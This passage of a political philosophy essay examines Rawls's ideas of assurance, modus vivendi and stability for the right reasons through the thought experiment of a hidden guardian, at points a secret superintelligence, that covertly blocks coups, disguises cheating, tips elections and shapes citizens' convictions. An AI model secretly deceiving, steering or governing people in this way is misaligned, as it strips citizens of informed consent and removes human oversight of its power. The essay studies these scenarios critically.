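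Weithman illustrates the dilemma with two gunners defending a city. If both stay at their posts, each has an even chance of capture. If one runs, he gets home safely, and the other has a 90 per cent chance of being killed. If both run, the chance of capture rises to 70 per cent. Each gunner has a reason to run whatever the other does, though both would be safer if both stayed than if both ran. Their commander could threaten deserters with severe punishment. The gunners might also have come to see a life of honour as part of their own good, so that neither wants to run while the other stays.

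The threat of punishment corresponds to the solution of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. He argued that people need a sovereign with overwhelming power to stop them from attacking one another. As Weithman presents it, Hobbes's sovereign stands above the system of cooperation and uses fear to deter people from defecting. The gunners' sense of honour corresponds to Rawls's solution. He argued that people who grow up under just institutions come to see a settled commitment to justice as good for them. He called this match between the right and the good congruence. For example, cheating would require constant pretence, and a cheat in a large society cannot choose whom to hurt, so her victims include her friends.

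A hidden guardian could stop the gunners from fleeing by jamming the gate behind them, a solution neither Hobbes nor Rawls considered. A gunner who tried to run would find the road closed and go back to his post, and his comrade would never learn that he had left it. The city would be safe, but both men would have the same desires and fears as before. A guardian could also undermine one of Rawls's reasons for being just. If it secretly made up for every unpaid tax, cheating would no longer hurt the cheat's friends, though she would still think it did.

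### Klosko's objections

Klosko (2015), in *Rawls, Weithman, and the Stability of Liberal Democracy*, argues that the choice between inherent and imposed stability is a false dichotomy. Existing democracies combine willing cooperation with coercion. Estimated rates of voluntary tax compliance were 83.1 per cent in the United States in 2006, about 78 per cent in Britain in 2003 and about 62 per cent in Italy in 2002, and all three states also punish evasion. Even Rawls's ideal society keeps some penalties, partly for people who do not find that being just is good for them. The tax figures are weaker evidence of motives than of conduct, since someone who pays on time for fear of an audit counts as a voluntary payer. Stability can still have several sources at once, as Klosko argues, and a guardian may supply a large or a small share of it.

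Klosko's other objection concerns the difference between a stable conception of justice and a stable regime. Rawls defined stability as a property of a conception of justice, and called the stability of a scheme of institutions a different though related topic. Klosko (2015), in *Stability*, accordingly separates conception stability, a conception's power to generate its own support, from political stability, which belongs to a regime. Klosko thinks Rawls cared about both and connected them with a very strong claim. In a well-ordered society, the support the conception generates would be enough to overcome prisoner's dilemmas and so keep the regime stable. Klosko finds this claim utopian because it would have to hold for almost everybody, it rests on a psychology that Rawls himself called rather speculative, and no well-ordered society has ever existed in which to test it.

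A guarded country could have political stability without conception stability. To find out whether it did, its historians would need to know how often the guardian had acted and against what.

The distinction also affects Rawls's case for his two principles. In *Justice as Fairness* he compared them with a rival that keeps the equal liberties but replaces the difference principle with average utility above a guaranteed minimum. Klosko argues that this rival would give people more on average, and that Rawls's reply relies heavily on the greater stability of the two principles. If the parties in the original position learned that a guardian could keep a society stable under any principles, the amount of stability would give them no reason to accept a smaller average share. Rawls would have to say, as he did, that the kind of stability matters too.

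### Trust and evident intention

Rawls's confidence that just institutions would win support came from a view of how people respond to one another. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls set out its main assumptions:

1. People can acquire a conception of justice and act on it.
2. When they believe that their institutions are just, they are ready to do their part, provided they have enough assurance that others will do theirs.
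3. When others do their part "with evident intention", people come to trust them.
4. This trust grows as cooperation succeeds over a longer time, and as people more willingly and steadily recognise the basic rights and liberties.

Rawls took from Rousseau's *Emile* the idea that people respond to the evident intentions behind others' actions as well as to what they gain from them. A woman whose lost purse is returned by a stranger will probably think well of him, but less so if she learns that a policeman made him return it. *A Theory of Justice* applies this idea to the course of a person's life. Children come to love parents who plainly love them, members of a group come to trust colleagues who plainly do their share, and citizens come to care about justice when they see that just institutions benefit them and the people they love. Each of these responses strengthens the others, so Rawls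 expected the forces that stabilize a just society to grow over time, up to some limit.

A backstop guardian that has never acted affects none of this. One that has acted interferes with assurance, since the officers who plotted the coups still look reliable to the colleagues who serve beside them. It also prevents a kind of repair. Rawls expected people who broke just rules to feel guilt towards those they had wronged, and he counted this guilt among the forces that help restore a just arrangement. Because nobody knows that the plotters did anything, nobody has had to forgive them or decide on what terms they could return to public life.

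Steering makes a just outcome look intended, whether or not anyone intended it. When the bill to take the vote from the religious minority died in committee, a family belonging to that minority might have concluded that their neighbours opposed it, and become less guarded with them and more willing to serve on the school board. This is exactly the response Rawls describes, but the family is responding to an intention that perhaps nobody had. The bill died because its sponsor missed a deadline, and he may still have wanted it to pass. The family's trust is well placed by luck if the committee would have rejected the bill anyway, but if the committee would have passed it, they are trusting people who were ready to disenfranchise them.

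Not every intervention has this effect. When the guardian stopped the bank run by getting accurate accounts to a journalist, the depositors who left their money in the bank made that decision themselves, based on true information. Anyone who trusts them more as a result has good reason to.

A shaping guardian leaves people's intentions genuine. The general who cannot imagine soldiers in a counting hall means it when he refuses, and citizens who trust him for it are right about him. But the guardian replaces the earlier process in which citizens would acquire a sense of justice by answering fair treatment with fairness. Rawls described two traditions about moral learning. In one, which runs from Hume to Sidgwick, moral training supplies motives that people lack, through praise, blame, reward and punishment. In the other, which includes Rousseau and Kant, people develop capacities they already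 have as they come to understand their place in society and the benefits of fair cooperation. Rawls's own account draws on both. The shaping guardian supplies motives, as in the first tradition, but needs little punishment to do so.

The guardian's good will is sincere in every version of the story, but it has no part in this process because it is not evident to anyone, so citizens cannot reciprocate it. Any gratitude and trust that the guardian's work produces go to the general, the committee and the constitution.

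### An assurance game

A numerical example can illustrate the assurance problem. A baker and a miller trade, and each can comply with the rules of fair dealing or defect by cheating. The table shows how well the baker does in each case, and the miller's results mirror hers.

| | Miller complies | Miller defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Baker complies** | 4 | 0 |
| **Baker defects** | 3 | 2 |

The baker has a sense of justice, so she would rather deal fairly with an honest miller (4) than cheat him (3). In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, she would do best by cheating an honest partner. But her worst result is to be the only honest party, so if she expects the miller to cheat, she prefers to cheat too. Weithman gives the same order of the four results for citizens of Rawls's well-ordered society when they choose whether to keep justice as a fixed policy. There are two equilibria, because neither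 party gains by switching alone when both deal fairly or when both cheat.

Let *p* be the chance that the miller complies. The baker can expect 4*p* from complying and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from defecting. Complying is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* is more than 2/3. A just person in this game will reluctantly cheat if she thinks that only 60 per cent of millers are honest.

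The threshold depends on the payoffs, and a person who stands to lose more by trusting others needs more assurance that they will comply. Thrasher and Vallier (2013), in *The Fragility of Consensus*, model Rawls's problem with a milder game, in which mutual compliance is worth 4, a lone complier gets 2 and anyone who defects gets 3. In this game, complying is the better choice once *p* exceeds 1/2.

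Hobbes's sovereign changes the table openly. If everyone knows that cheats pay a fine worth 1, the baker complies whenever *p* is above 1/3. If the fine is worth 2, the baker complies if there is any chance that the miller is honest. The fine also helps because the baker knows that the miller knows about it. Rawls accepted this use of penalties even among just people. He thought that sanctions in a well-ordered society would be mild and that officials might never need to apply them, since the main purpose of sanctions is to let citizens trust one another. He added that general belief in a sovereign's power can be enough to create this trust.

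Conversely, a hidden guardian has power but no reputation. Suppose it secretly takes 2 from every cheat, through lost parcels and cancelled orders. If the baker thinks that 60 per cent of millers are honest, she expects 2.4 from complying and 2.6 from defecting, so she cheats. The guardian then reduces her payoff to 0.6, and she blames the post office for the loss. If enough people noticed that cheats had bad luck, they might start to behave better out of a superstition about dishonest money, but the guardian would then have begun to lose its secrecy.

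### When assurance is false

A hidden guardian can change how honest people appear to be. Suppose 60 per cent of the population are like the baker and comply when they expect enough others to, while the other 40 per cent always cheat. The guardian disguises three quarters of the cheating as accidents, so that a missing sack of flour seems to have fallen off a train, and people come to believe that 90 per cent of their partners are honest. The baker now expects 3.6 from complying and 2.9 from defecting, so she complies. At the true figure of 60 per cent, complying is worth 2.4 to her and defecting 2.6, so she would do better to defect.

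If the baker and everyone like her learned the truth, each would have a reason to stop complying. As they stopped, the true figure would fall from 60 per cent towards zero, and everyone would end up with 2. Disclosure can therefore destroy an order that had worked for decades, even though nobody's sense of justice has weakened. This risk also gives the guardian an argument for keeping quiet, because the honest citizens, who lose most from the cheating, average 2.4 under the illusion and would get only 2 after a collapse.

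The government could prevent the collapse by announcing a fine worth 1 on the day the secret came out. Complying would then be worth 2.4 to the baker and defecting only 1.6, so she would carry on as before. But the country would need a visible police force to replace the hidden guardian.

Some of the 40 per cent may simply care about money more than fairness. Others may be envious, willing to give something up in order to deprive someone who has more. Manolatos (2018), in *Rawlsian Stability and the Hazards of Envy*, thinks the game-theoretic reading of Rawls neglects envy, and points out that *A Theory of Justice* discusses it in separate sections, as a danger to a just society distinct from free-riding and lack of assurance. Rawls's remedy was to give everyone the secure standing of an equal citizen and to allow only those inequalities that benefit the worst off.

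Game theory can represent envy if the payoffs change. If the miller gains an extra 1.5 from seeing the baker end up with nothing, cheating an honest baker is worth 4.5 to him, more than the 4 he gets from dealing fairly. But Manolatos is right that assurance will not help with this miller, because he does better by cheating the baker even when he is certain she is honest. A guardian that only hides misconduct cannot counter this kind of envy. One that steers might keep the grandest houses out of the newspapers, and one that shapes could try to raise children who do not compare themselves with others.

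False assurance can also become true. Suppose the same country has just come out of a civil war. 90 per cent of its people would comply if they expected others to, and 10 per cent always cheat, but the war has led people to guess that about half of their partners are honest. At that figure complying is worth 2 and defecting 2.5, so almost everyone cheats, including people who would much prefer not to. The guardian then makes it look as if 90 per cent are honest. Those who were waiting for assurance start to comply, and within a few years 90 per cent really are honest. The guardian can then stop disguising anything, and the appearance will still be accurate.

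With these payoffs, a guardian can leave if more than two thirds of the population are willing to comply once assured. If fewer are willing, it has to keep deceiving people indefinitely or find some other support for the order. Citizens cannot tell which situation they are in, since they observe 90 per cent honesty in both. Even a country where the guardian can leave might have trouble if the deception were revealed. Its people would learn that the early record was false and might reasonably question the recent one. If their confidence fell below two thirds before they had checked, they could return to the old equilibrium.

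A game between a baker and a miller shows little about how trust spreads or fails across a population of thirty million. Vallier's *Three Concepts of Political Stability* (2017) studies that subject with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple agents interact according to set rules. It distinguishes durability, a high level of trust and cooperation, from balance, little variation in the short run, and from immunity, the ability to withstand agents who do not comply. A country with a steering guardian could appear highly durable and balanced while its immunity remained unknown, because the guardian deals with the people who would have tested it. A simulation can show which patterns of behaviour would keep cooperation going, but not whether real citizens follow those patterns or whether their trust in one another is deserved.

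Thrasher and Vallier doubt that Rawls solved the assurance problem even for an honest society. In his later work, citizens reassure each other partly through public reason, which means arguing about basic political questions from values they can all share. Thrasher and Vallier argue that this assurance is fragile in a diverse society, where doubts about other people's commitment can spread until cooperation breaks down. They propose that a society can instead rely on "choreographers", social mechanisms that coordinate people's behaviour without requiring them to agree on principles. At a traffic light, for example, drivers with nothing else in common stop at red because each expects the others to go on green.

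A guardian could act as a choreographer. Over many years it might encourage broadcasters to treat the electoral court's ruling as the end of a contest, until each party concedes when the court rules against it because it expects the other to do the same. The guardian would still be steering citizens, and they might resent it if they found out. But the custom does not depend on a false belief about how honest people are, so it could survive disclosure much better than the disguised thefts of flour. Similarly, a driver who learned that a secret superintelligence had been timing the traffic lights for sixty years would still stop at red.

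## Modus vivendi: order that depends on the balance of power

Rawls thought that a constitution could rest on people's interests, though it would be less secure than it looked. He called such an arrangement a modus vivendi. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) explained the term with a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Sensible negotiators draft the terms so that it is public knowledge that neither state would gain by breaking them. Each state then keeps the treaty because doing so serves its national interest, including its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties, but both remain ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Suppose two rivals agree to keep no more than ten gunboats each on a shared river. The limit holds for thirty years, until a civil war ruins one of them and the other launches an eleventh boat within a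 month.

Rawls's other example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. They came to tolerate each other reluctantly, because the only alternative was endless civil war. Toleration would have ended if either faith had become dominant. Rawls thought that any social unity founded on self-interest, group interest or political bargaining was fragile in the same way. In his view, even skilful constitutional design doesn't change this if it relies only on interests.

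### Overlapping consensus

Rawls contrasted a modus vivendi with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different comprehensive doctrines each support the same political conception of justice on moral grounds. His model case contains three views. One is a religion that values free faith and therefore toleration. Another is a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The last is not a system at all, only a loose collection of values together with the belief that political values such as equal liberty normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. An overlapping consensus of this kind differs from a modus vivendi in three ways:

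1. Its object is moral. Citizens agree on a conception of justice, including ideas about persons and society, and not merely on obeying certain authorities.
2. Its grounds are moral. Each citizen supports the conception for reasons that their own doctrine supplies.
3. It is stable under shifts in power. People who hold one of the doctrines would go on supporting the conception even if their doctrine became dominant.

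Rawls tested whether people support a conception of justice for its own sake by asking whether their support would survive shifts in power. The sixteenth-century truce between Catholics and Protestants fails this test. The consensus need not include everyone, however. A few small sects that would persecute others if they had the power do little harm, as long as most people are confident that power will stay with those who support the conception on its merits.

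A modus vivendi can grow into an overlapping consensus, though Rawls expected this to take generations. Suppose people accept liberal institutions only to avoid a war. Most of them have never worked out whether these institutions follow from their religion, are compatible with it or contradict it, so they can come to value the institutions before they settle the question. The institutions put basic liberties beyond political bargaining, so nobody has to fear losing them at the next election. They also give people a shared way of arguing about justice and encourage habits such as meeting opponents halfway. If believers later find that the institutions conflict with their religion, many will revise the religion. Rawls suggested that it is hard to keep believing people are damned after cooperating with them on fair terms for a long time.

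A hidden guardian could help with this. In the early years of a truce, it might stop an arson attack on a chapel that would have restarted the war. Forty years later, the grandchildren of both sides might support toleration on principle, whichever side was larger. The guardian would have given the two sides time to cooperate, and their own experience of cooperation would have changed their minds.

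### The withdrawal test

The case for calling the hidden guardian's order a modus vivendi has three premises:

1. The order rests on the guardian's power.
2. The order would fail if that power disappeared.
3. An order that depends on the distribution of power is a modus vivendi.

The guardian's power can help support an order that would last without it. To find out whether an order needs the guardian, we can apply the withdrawal test, which means considering whether the order would last if the guardian's power disappeared.

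The guardian has to disappear silently, because an announcement would instead test how citizens react to the truth. The test is also about whether the republic needs the guardian now. A republic that would have fallen in its tenth year without help may need none in its sixtieth. And the order has to last through ordinary crises, since almost any country could manage two quiet weeks alone.

The order does not depend on the power of a backstop guardian that has never acted, because the guardian has never rescued it and cannot give confidence to citizens who don't know it exists. But sixty years without an intervention are only weak evidence that the order would survive without the guardian. Suppose that a serious crisis comes once every ten years, that crises are independent of one another, and that a sturdy country has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each one unaided, while a shaky country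 has a 90 per cent chance. Over sixty years, the sturdy country has about a 94 per cent chance of never needing its guardian, and the shaky one has about a 53 per cent chance. Someone who initially thought the country was equally likely to be sturdy or shaky should now be only about 64 per cent confident that it is sturdy.

The premises fit a steering guardian best. If the undetected superintelligence had lost its power a week before the deadline for the bill against the religious minority, the sponsor would probably have filed it on time. The courts might then have struck the law down, which would mean the country could have protected this right without the guardian. Or they might have upheld it, which would mean only the guardian was keeping the minority from being disenfranchised. The withdrawal test can have different results for different parts of the same order.

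A guardian that steers a society for a long time can also create the dependence that the withdrawal test detects. Foresters who put out every small fire let dead wood build up, until a fire starts that they cannot control. Similarly, citizens who have never heard of a coup plot see little reason to divide command of their army or prepare their judges for an emergency. Their country might fail the withdrawal test today even though it would have coped if the guardian had never existed.

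A shaping guardian may do better than a steering one on the withdrawal test, which measures whether an order needs its guardian now. If the shaping guardian's power disappeared on the night of the election crisis, the general would still refuse, and the order could last indefinitely if teachers and parents now pass on the same convictions without its help. But the test does not detect how citizens acquired the convictions that make the guardian unnecessary.

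### Why the label mostly does not fit

An order that would collapse without its guardian is not necessarily a modus vivendi, because an order can depend on the distribution of power without being one. For example, a small democracy may survive only because an ally's navy deters a hostile neighbour from invading and abolishing its constitution. Its Catholics, Protestants and atheists may still all support equal liberty on principle, and a successful invasion would not show that they had only been keeping a truce with each other.

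Rawls's own test is narrower because it concerns shifts of power among the doctrines citizens hold. To apply it to the guarded country, we would imagine the largest church growing from 30 to 70 per cent of the population and ask whether its members would still want everyone to have the vote. The guardian's disappearance is a different kind of change, because it makes no doctrine stronger relative to the others.

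A guardian that secretly maximizes happiness is a partial exception, because it resembles a sect with one member and overwhelming power. Rawls doubted that utilitarians could belong to a stable consensus except under special assumptions about what people want, since suppressing some people's liberties might otherwise maximize welfare. This guardian likewise respects liberty only as long as doing so maximizes happiness. But it isn't keeping a truce with the citizens either, because they have no power that would force it to bargain.

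The citizens' motives also count against calling this order a modus vivendi. The states in Rawls's example know the balance of power and keep their treaty because of it, but a guardian the citizens have never heard of cannot be their reason for obeying the law. Rawls later wrote that a well-ordered society is stable because its citizens are satisfied with its basic structure, and not because of "perceived threats or dangers from outside forces," and the guardian is an outside force that nobody perceives.

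A critic of the guardian could reply that Rawls worried about more than motives. He also complained that the unity of a modus vivendi is merely apparent, because it lasts only while circumstances happen to stay favorable. The steered republic has the same serious defect if it depends on the guardian's continued presence and good will. But this shows only that the order is fragile, and most people may still sincerely support it.

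The label does fit one kind of guarded country. Suppose the followers of two faiths still believe the state should suppress the other faith, and a guardian keeps the two sides evenly matched. It steers new jobs towards districts where the smaller faith needs voters, and ensures neither side's militia gets better rifles than the other's. Each side tolerates the other because it can see that the other is strong, though neither knows why the balance has held for so long. This is a modus vivendi in Rawls's full sense, and it would still be one without the guardian, though it might not last as long.

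### Imposed stability with moral appearances

Why most citizens comply can vary independently of whether their own motives are enough to keep the order going under strain. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Citizens' own motives are enough | A separate power makes up the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| **Most comply from conviction** | An overlapping consensus | A republic that needs its steering guardian |
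| **Most comply from interest** | A modus vivendi, while the balance lasts | Subjects of Hobbes's sovereign |

The republic that needs its steering guardian has imposed stability, rather than an overlapping consensus or a modus vivendi, because a separate power supplies what its institutions fail to produce. It looks to everyone like a society held together by moral agreement, and much of that agreement may be real. The midwife in the capital believes in equal liberty and would still believe in it if her own church came to power. But she wrongly thinks that enough people share her conviction, or hold it firmly enough, to keep the country just.

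The steered republic improves on a modus vivendi in that most of its citizens are not waiting for a chance to oppress their neighbours, but it leaves them less prepared for a breakdown. Parties to a truce, such as sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, know that it is a truce and what they have to fear if it ends. They therefore watch the balance of power and have some reason to look for a better basis for peace. The citizens of the steered republic believe they already have one, so they would have less reason to prepare for the guardian's failure.

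A country with a backstop guardian that has never acted belongs with the overlapping consensus, provided the country could manage without it. So does a country whose shaping guardian has finished its work, if these two things are all that matter. Anyone who finds that result hard to accept must think the origin of people's convictions matters too.

### What the defenders of modus vivendi require

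Some philosophers think that Rawls asked too much, and that a modus vivendi is a respectable goal for a divided society. In *Modus Vivendi Beyond the Social Contract*, Fossen (2017) takes their central idea to be that peace has priority over justice. A hidden guardian can be extremely good at keeping the peace, so it might meet this lower standard even where it fails Rawls's.

John Horton's version seems at first the broadest. As Fossen presents it, any settlement counts as a modus vivendi if it keeps people safe from violence and the parties generally find it acceptable. Horton rejects Rawls's sharp contrast between interest and morality, so people may accept a settlement for moral, cultural or practical reasons as well as selfish ones. The citizens of the guarded country could therefore act from conviction and still have a modus vivendi in Horton's sense.

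But Horton does not count a peace that rests entirely on suppression or tyranny as a modus vivendi, and on Fossen's reading he also rules out acceptance that comes from blatant manipulation, coercion or violence. A shaping guardian's manipulation is hidden, but it would be strange to object to propaganda only when people notice it. If manipulated acceptance does not count, the shaping guardian fails Horton's standard as well as Rawls's.

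Fossen doubts that Horton can distinguish a genuine modus vivendi from the peace of Hobbes's subjects without saying more about what makes acceptance voluntary. Saying more would involve Horton in the kind of moral argument he hoped to avoid. The hidden guardian makes the problem harder. An observer could learn that Hobbes's subjects are afraid by asking them. The guarded citizens do not fear or resist the guardian, and they tell every pollster that they accept their constitution, so if anything is wrong with their acceptance, it has to be something they cannot report.

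Fossen also asks whether people can be mistaken about whether they have a modus vivendi. If it requires only that people actually accept the arrangement, they cannot be mistaken, and the guarded country has one. If calling an arrangement a modus vivendi means judging it acceptable, they can be mistaken, and not knowing who holds power is an obvious way to get it wrong. Fossen prefers to start from the question "what can I live with?", asked by a person facing authorities that make claims on her. The midwife can ask this about the tax office and the courts, and perhaps decide to put up with them while she campaigns for changes, but she cannot ask it about the hidden guardian.

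Under definitions that focus on bargaining, some guarded countries have a modus vivendi and others don't. *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy* (Rossi, 2010) defines a modus vivendi as an agreement on a stable political framework that at least one party, and typically most, joins for prudential reasons or for reasons incompatible with liberal citizenship. By this definition, a guarded country of sincere liberals does not have one, but a country where many citizens are only being prudent does, whether or not it has a guardian.

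Rossi also reports a definition by Gerald Gaus with four conditions. The agreement promotes the interests or values of both sides, gives neither everything it wants, and divides the gains largely according to their relative power. It lasts only while each side judges that this is the best deal it can get, or that a better one is not worth the effort. That judgment could be mistaken, as when two hostile states keep a treaty because each wrongly believes that the other has hidden missiles. Rawls's treaty rules this out, because it is public knowledge that neither side would gain by breaking the terms. A guardian that kept two faiths at peace by making each overestimate the other's power could satisfy Gaus's condition about judgment, but the gains would then follow perceived power, while Gaus's definition refers to actual relative power.

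John Gray's defence of modus vivendi begins from value pluralism, the view that there are many good ways of life and that reason does not rank one above all the others. On this view, people need common institutions in which different ways of life can coexist, but not common values. *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?* (2019) prefers this approach to more orthodox defences of liberalism, at least for how it can deal with diversity. A backstop guardian could protect Gray's institutions without reducing that diversity. A shaping guardian that quietly made inconvenient religions die out would defeat the institutions' purpose. Secrecy is a further problem. Gentile (2018), in *Modus vivendi liberalism, practice-dependence and political legitimacy*, describes Gray's project as one of compromise and bargaining among communities. If a steering guardian has arranged the outcome, the communities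 may get excellent terms, but they have not reached them by bargaining.

David McCabe relies more explicitly on what citizens accept. In his modus vivendi liberalism, people who would prefer a state based on their own religion may accept a liberal state as second best, each for their own reasons. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Modus Vivendi Liberalism*, a critical review of McCabe's book, calls this a gamble. Citizens give up using the state to promote their own values in exchange for an assurance that nobody will use it against them. McCabe (2010), in *The limits of modus vivendi liberalism*, concedes that the view is not entirely satisfying and raises the worry that it manages moral conflict without resolving it. According to Gentile, he also accepts some instability in order to include citizens who are not liberals. A hidden guardian would spare citizens that instability, but they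 would be gambling without knowing that someone had fixed the outcome.

McCabe would reject the shaping guardian. He thinks a liberal state has to educate its citizens in civic virtue but, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece, may not put "loyalty drugs in the water". Schoolbooks designed by a superintelligence to make disloyalty unthinkable would be hard to distinguish from such a drug. McCabe's compulsory schooling, by contrast, includes critical thought and knowledge of other ways of life, and citizens know that the state provides it.

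Even fully informed acceptance may not make a regime legitimate. Gentile imagines a state in which most people support a caste system and a small minority accepts it as second best because opposing it would endanger their position. Everyone accepts the regime, yet it is not legitimate by liberal standards. McCabe can exclude it with his principle that everyone's interests matter equally, but Gentile replies that this brings back the kind of moral premise a realistic theory was supposed to avoid. A faithful guardian could satisfy the principle of equal interests better than most governments do, so the objection to the guardian has to concern what citizens have accepted and how much they need to know for their acceptance to count.

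Parties to a compromise need to know roughly what they are giving up and who will settle their disputes. They don't need to know everything. Few people know how their country's army gets its fuel, and nobody thinks this invalidates their acceptance of the constitution. If a guardian is only a backstop and has never acted, the parties still know what they need to, because the courts and the voters have in fact settled everything. This remains mostly true if the guardian blocks a forged recording, but not if it decides elections. A candidate who loses by four thousand votes and concedes has agreed to give way to the voters' choice. If the guardian produced that margin by delaying trains, he has actually given way to a guardian with whom he had no agreement.

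## Stability for the right reasons: endorsement by citizens who do not know they are guided

The candidate who concedes after the guardian has delayed the trains accepts defeat in good faith, but he is mistaken about why he lost. Rawls wanted citizens' loyalty to rest on better information than this, and he came to call the result "stability for the right reasons." The phrase comes from his "Reply to Habermas" (March 1995), reprinted in the expanded *Political Liberalism* (2005), and he used it again in his introduction to the book's 1996 paperback.

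The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas asked whether an overlapping consensus, in which Catholics, Kantians and everyone else support the same conception of justice, shows only that the conception is useful for keeping the peace. He thought Rawls had blurred the difference between acceptance, which is a fact about what people believe, and acceptability, which depends on whether they have good reason to believe it. A shaping guardian could separate the two completely, because it could bring thirty million people to accept almost any conception of justice, good or bad.

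In his reply, Rawls connected stability with three kinds of justification. Besch, in *Public justification in political liberalism*, explains how they fit together. A conception of justice is justified pro tanto (as far as it goes) if its political values alone can answer nearly all basic political questions. It is fully justified for a citizen who has also worked out how it fits her own religion or philosophy. Public justification is addressed to other people and uses reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept on equal terms. On this view, an overlapping consensus matters because citizens have reasoned their way to it, and agreement reached in another way proves little, however many people share it.

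Interpreters of Rawls disagree about whose acceptance counts. Jonathan Quong thinks Rawls meant only the imaginary citizens of an ideal, well-ordered society. Besch replies that public justification, in its most basic role, treats actual reasonable people as its equal co-authors. On Quong's reading, a guardian could say that it upholds principles ideal citizens would accept, and that the actual population's opinions are irrelevant. On Besch's reading, the actual population has to take part, but a guardian that shapes people's views has already determined much of what they contribute.

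In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) wrote that stability for the right reasons rests on "firm allegiance to a democratic society's political (moral) ideals and values". He gave two examples of societies without it. In the first, Catholics and Protestants keep a truce, which might even produce a constitution as liberal as the American one. In the second, citizens accept the basic liberties as moral principles, but none of them will tolerate their own religion or philosophy losing influence. If its numbers fall, they will resist or break the laws they blame for the decline, even though their liberties are completely secure.

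A steering guardian could keep this second kind of society calm for sixty years by making sure that no congregation shrank noticeably. The society's members would sincerely praise equal liberty, and nobody, including them, would find out that their loyalty was conditional.

### The forces that secure a just order

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls contrasted two ways of caring about stability. One treats it as a practical matter. We work out a conception of justice that seems sound to us, then look for any effective way to bring others round, with penalties for those we cannot persuade. Rawls rejected this approach because he thought the stability of a conception of justice should be judged by "the nature of the forces that secure it". People who grow up under just institutions should acquire a reasoned and informed allegiance to them, strong enough to resist the normal temptations to injustice.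 A liberal conception of justice has to win this support by addressing each citizen's reason. Otherwise, Rawls thought, it would explain only how those in power can satisfy themselves, by their own convictions, that they are acting properly.

A hidden guardian may check its conduct against the principles of justice every day, and be right every time, but it has nobody to satisfy except itself. Rawls's 1997 account of legitimacy does not make its guidance legitimate, because that account concerns power that belongs to the citizens as a body, which officials exercise on their behalf. Rawls wrote that we exercise political power properly only when we sincerely believe that the reasons we would offer are sufficient, and reasonably think that other citizens could accept them. A sincere guardian could have excellent reasons ready in case anyone asked, but they would not turn its decisions into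 the citizens' own, because no citizen has lent it any power.

Stability for the right reasons involves three requirements that are easy to run together:

1. Citizens act from the principles of justice, and do not merely conform to them.
2. Their allegiance is informed.
3. Their allegiance is what keeps the order stable.

In an open society, these would tend to go together. A hidden guardian can satisfy some without the others, as the table shows.

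| | Citizens act from the principles | Their allegiance is informed | Their allegiance keeps the order stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backstop guardian that has never acted** | Yes | Yes about their institutions, no about the guardian | Yes, if they could manage alone |
| **Backstop guardian that has stopped coups** | Most do | Partly, since they overrate some people's loyalty | Not if the coups would have succeeded |
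| **Steering guardian** | Most do | No, since they misunderstand why crises ended well | Not where the guardian's help was decisive |
| **Shaping guardian that has finished its work** | Apparently | No, since they misunderstand where their convictions came from | Yes |

The steering guardian also affects what Rawls called political autonomy: citizens' legal independence, their assured integrity and their equal share in exercising political power. If the guardian picks the president, thirty million people still have equal shares in the decision, but the guardian has already made it. Calming a bank run by getting accurate figures to a journalist, by contrast, leaves everyone's share of power unchanged.

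Rawls distinguished political autonomy from moral autonomy, the ideal of critically examining one's deepest aims. He did not require moral autonomy, since many religious citizens can reasonably reject it. A follower of Rawls who objects to a shaping guardian must therefore object to how it gave citizens their fundamental beliefs, not to the fact that they never question them, since plenty of free citizens never question theirs either.

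### Acting from principles and conforming to them

The table lists shaped citizens as only "apparently" acting from the principles of justice, because it is not obvious what acting from a principle involves. The same question arises in *Artificial Persons*, where Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI without feelings could in principle count as a person in Rawls's political sense, although they do not think any current system does. A person in this sense needs a sense of justice, which includes an effective desire to act from the principles, so their argument fails if this desire has to be a conscious feeling.

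Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that Rawls cared about how reliable people's commitment is, not how it feels. People who act from the principles would keep to them in all political circumstances, including those where they would gain by breaking them, while people who merely conform will defect when conditions change. They add that Rawls assumed this commitment in human citizens and offered no way to verify it. Kant thought that people cannot be certain even of their own motives, so it would be unfair to ask an AI for proof.

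By this standard, the general who grew up with the guardian's school readers acts from the principles, because he would refuse to occupy the counting centres even if his own party were losing or someone offered him a fortune. The sponsor of the bill against the religious minority does not act from them, since he left the minority's vote alone only because he missed a deadline.

The standard gives a stranger result when a backstop guardian has to act. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest several things that could make an AI's commitment robust, including training, a written constitution, and surrounding software that intercepts the AI's proposals when they break the rules. A guardian that keeps the army's trucks from starting also intercepts forbidden actions, and it makes the country's conduct very robust. But a general who has ordered the trucks out is plainly not acting from the principles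 of justice.

They could reply that the software is part of the AI agent, somewhat as a conscience is part of a person, while the guardian is not part of the general. This seems right, but it means that reliable good conduct is not enough unless the reliability comes from the agent's own commitment. We then need a way to say where the agent ends. Rawls's account of equilibrium raised the same difficulty about the boundary of a society.

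### A guardian that never has to act

A backstop guardian that never acts resembles Black, a character in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's paper "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969). Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would prefer not to reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will intervene only if Jones is going to decide otherwise. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wanted, so Black does nothing.

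Jones could not have done anything else, because Black would have stopped him. Yet Jones seems fully responsible for what he did. Frankfurt concluded that people can be responsible for an action even if they had no alternative. Black's presence played no part in why Jones acted, so it neither excuses him nor reduces the credit he deserves.

The same reasoning applies to the general who refuses to occupy the counting centres while a backstop guardian listens to his telephone calls. The refusal is his own, and he deserves credit for it. If every crisis for sixty years has ended this way, without the guardian stepping in, the citizens also deserve credit for their country's survival. Rawls asked which forces secure a just order, and in that case the guardian has not been one of them.

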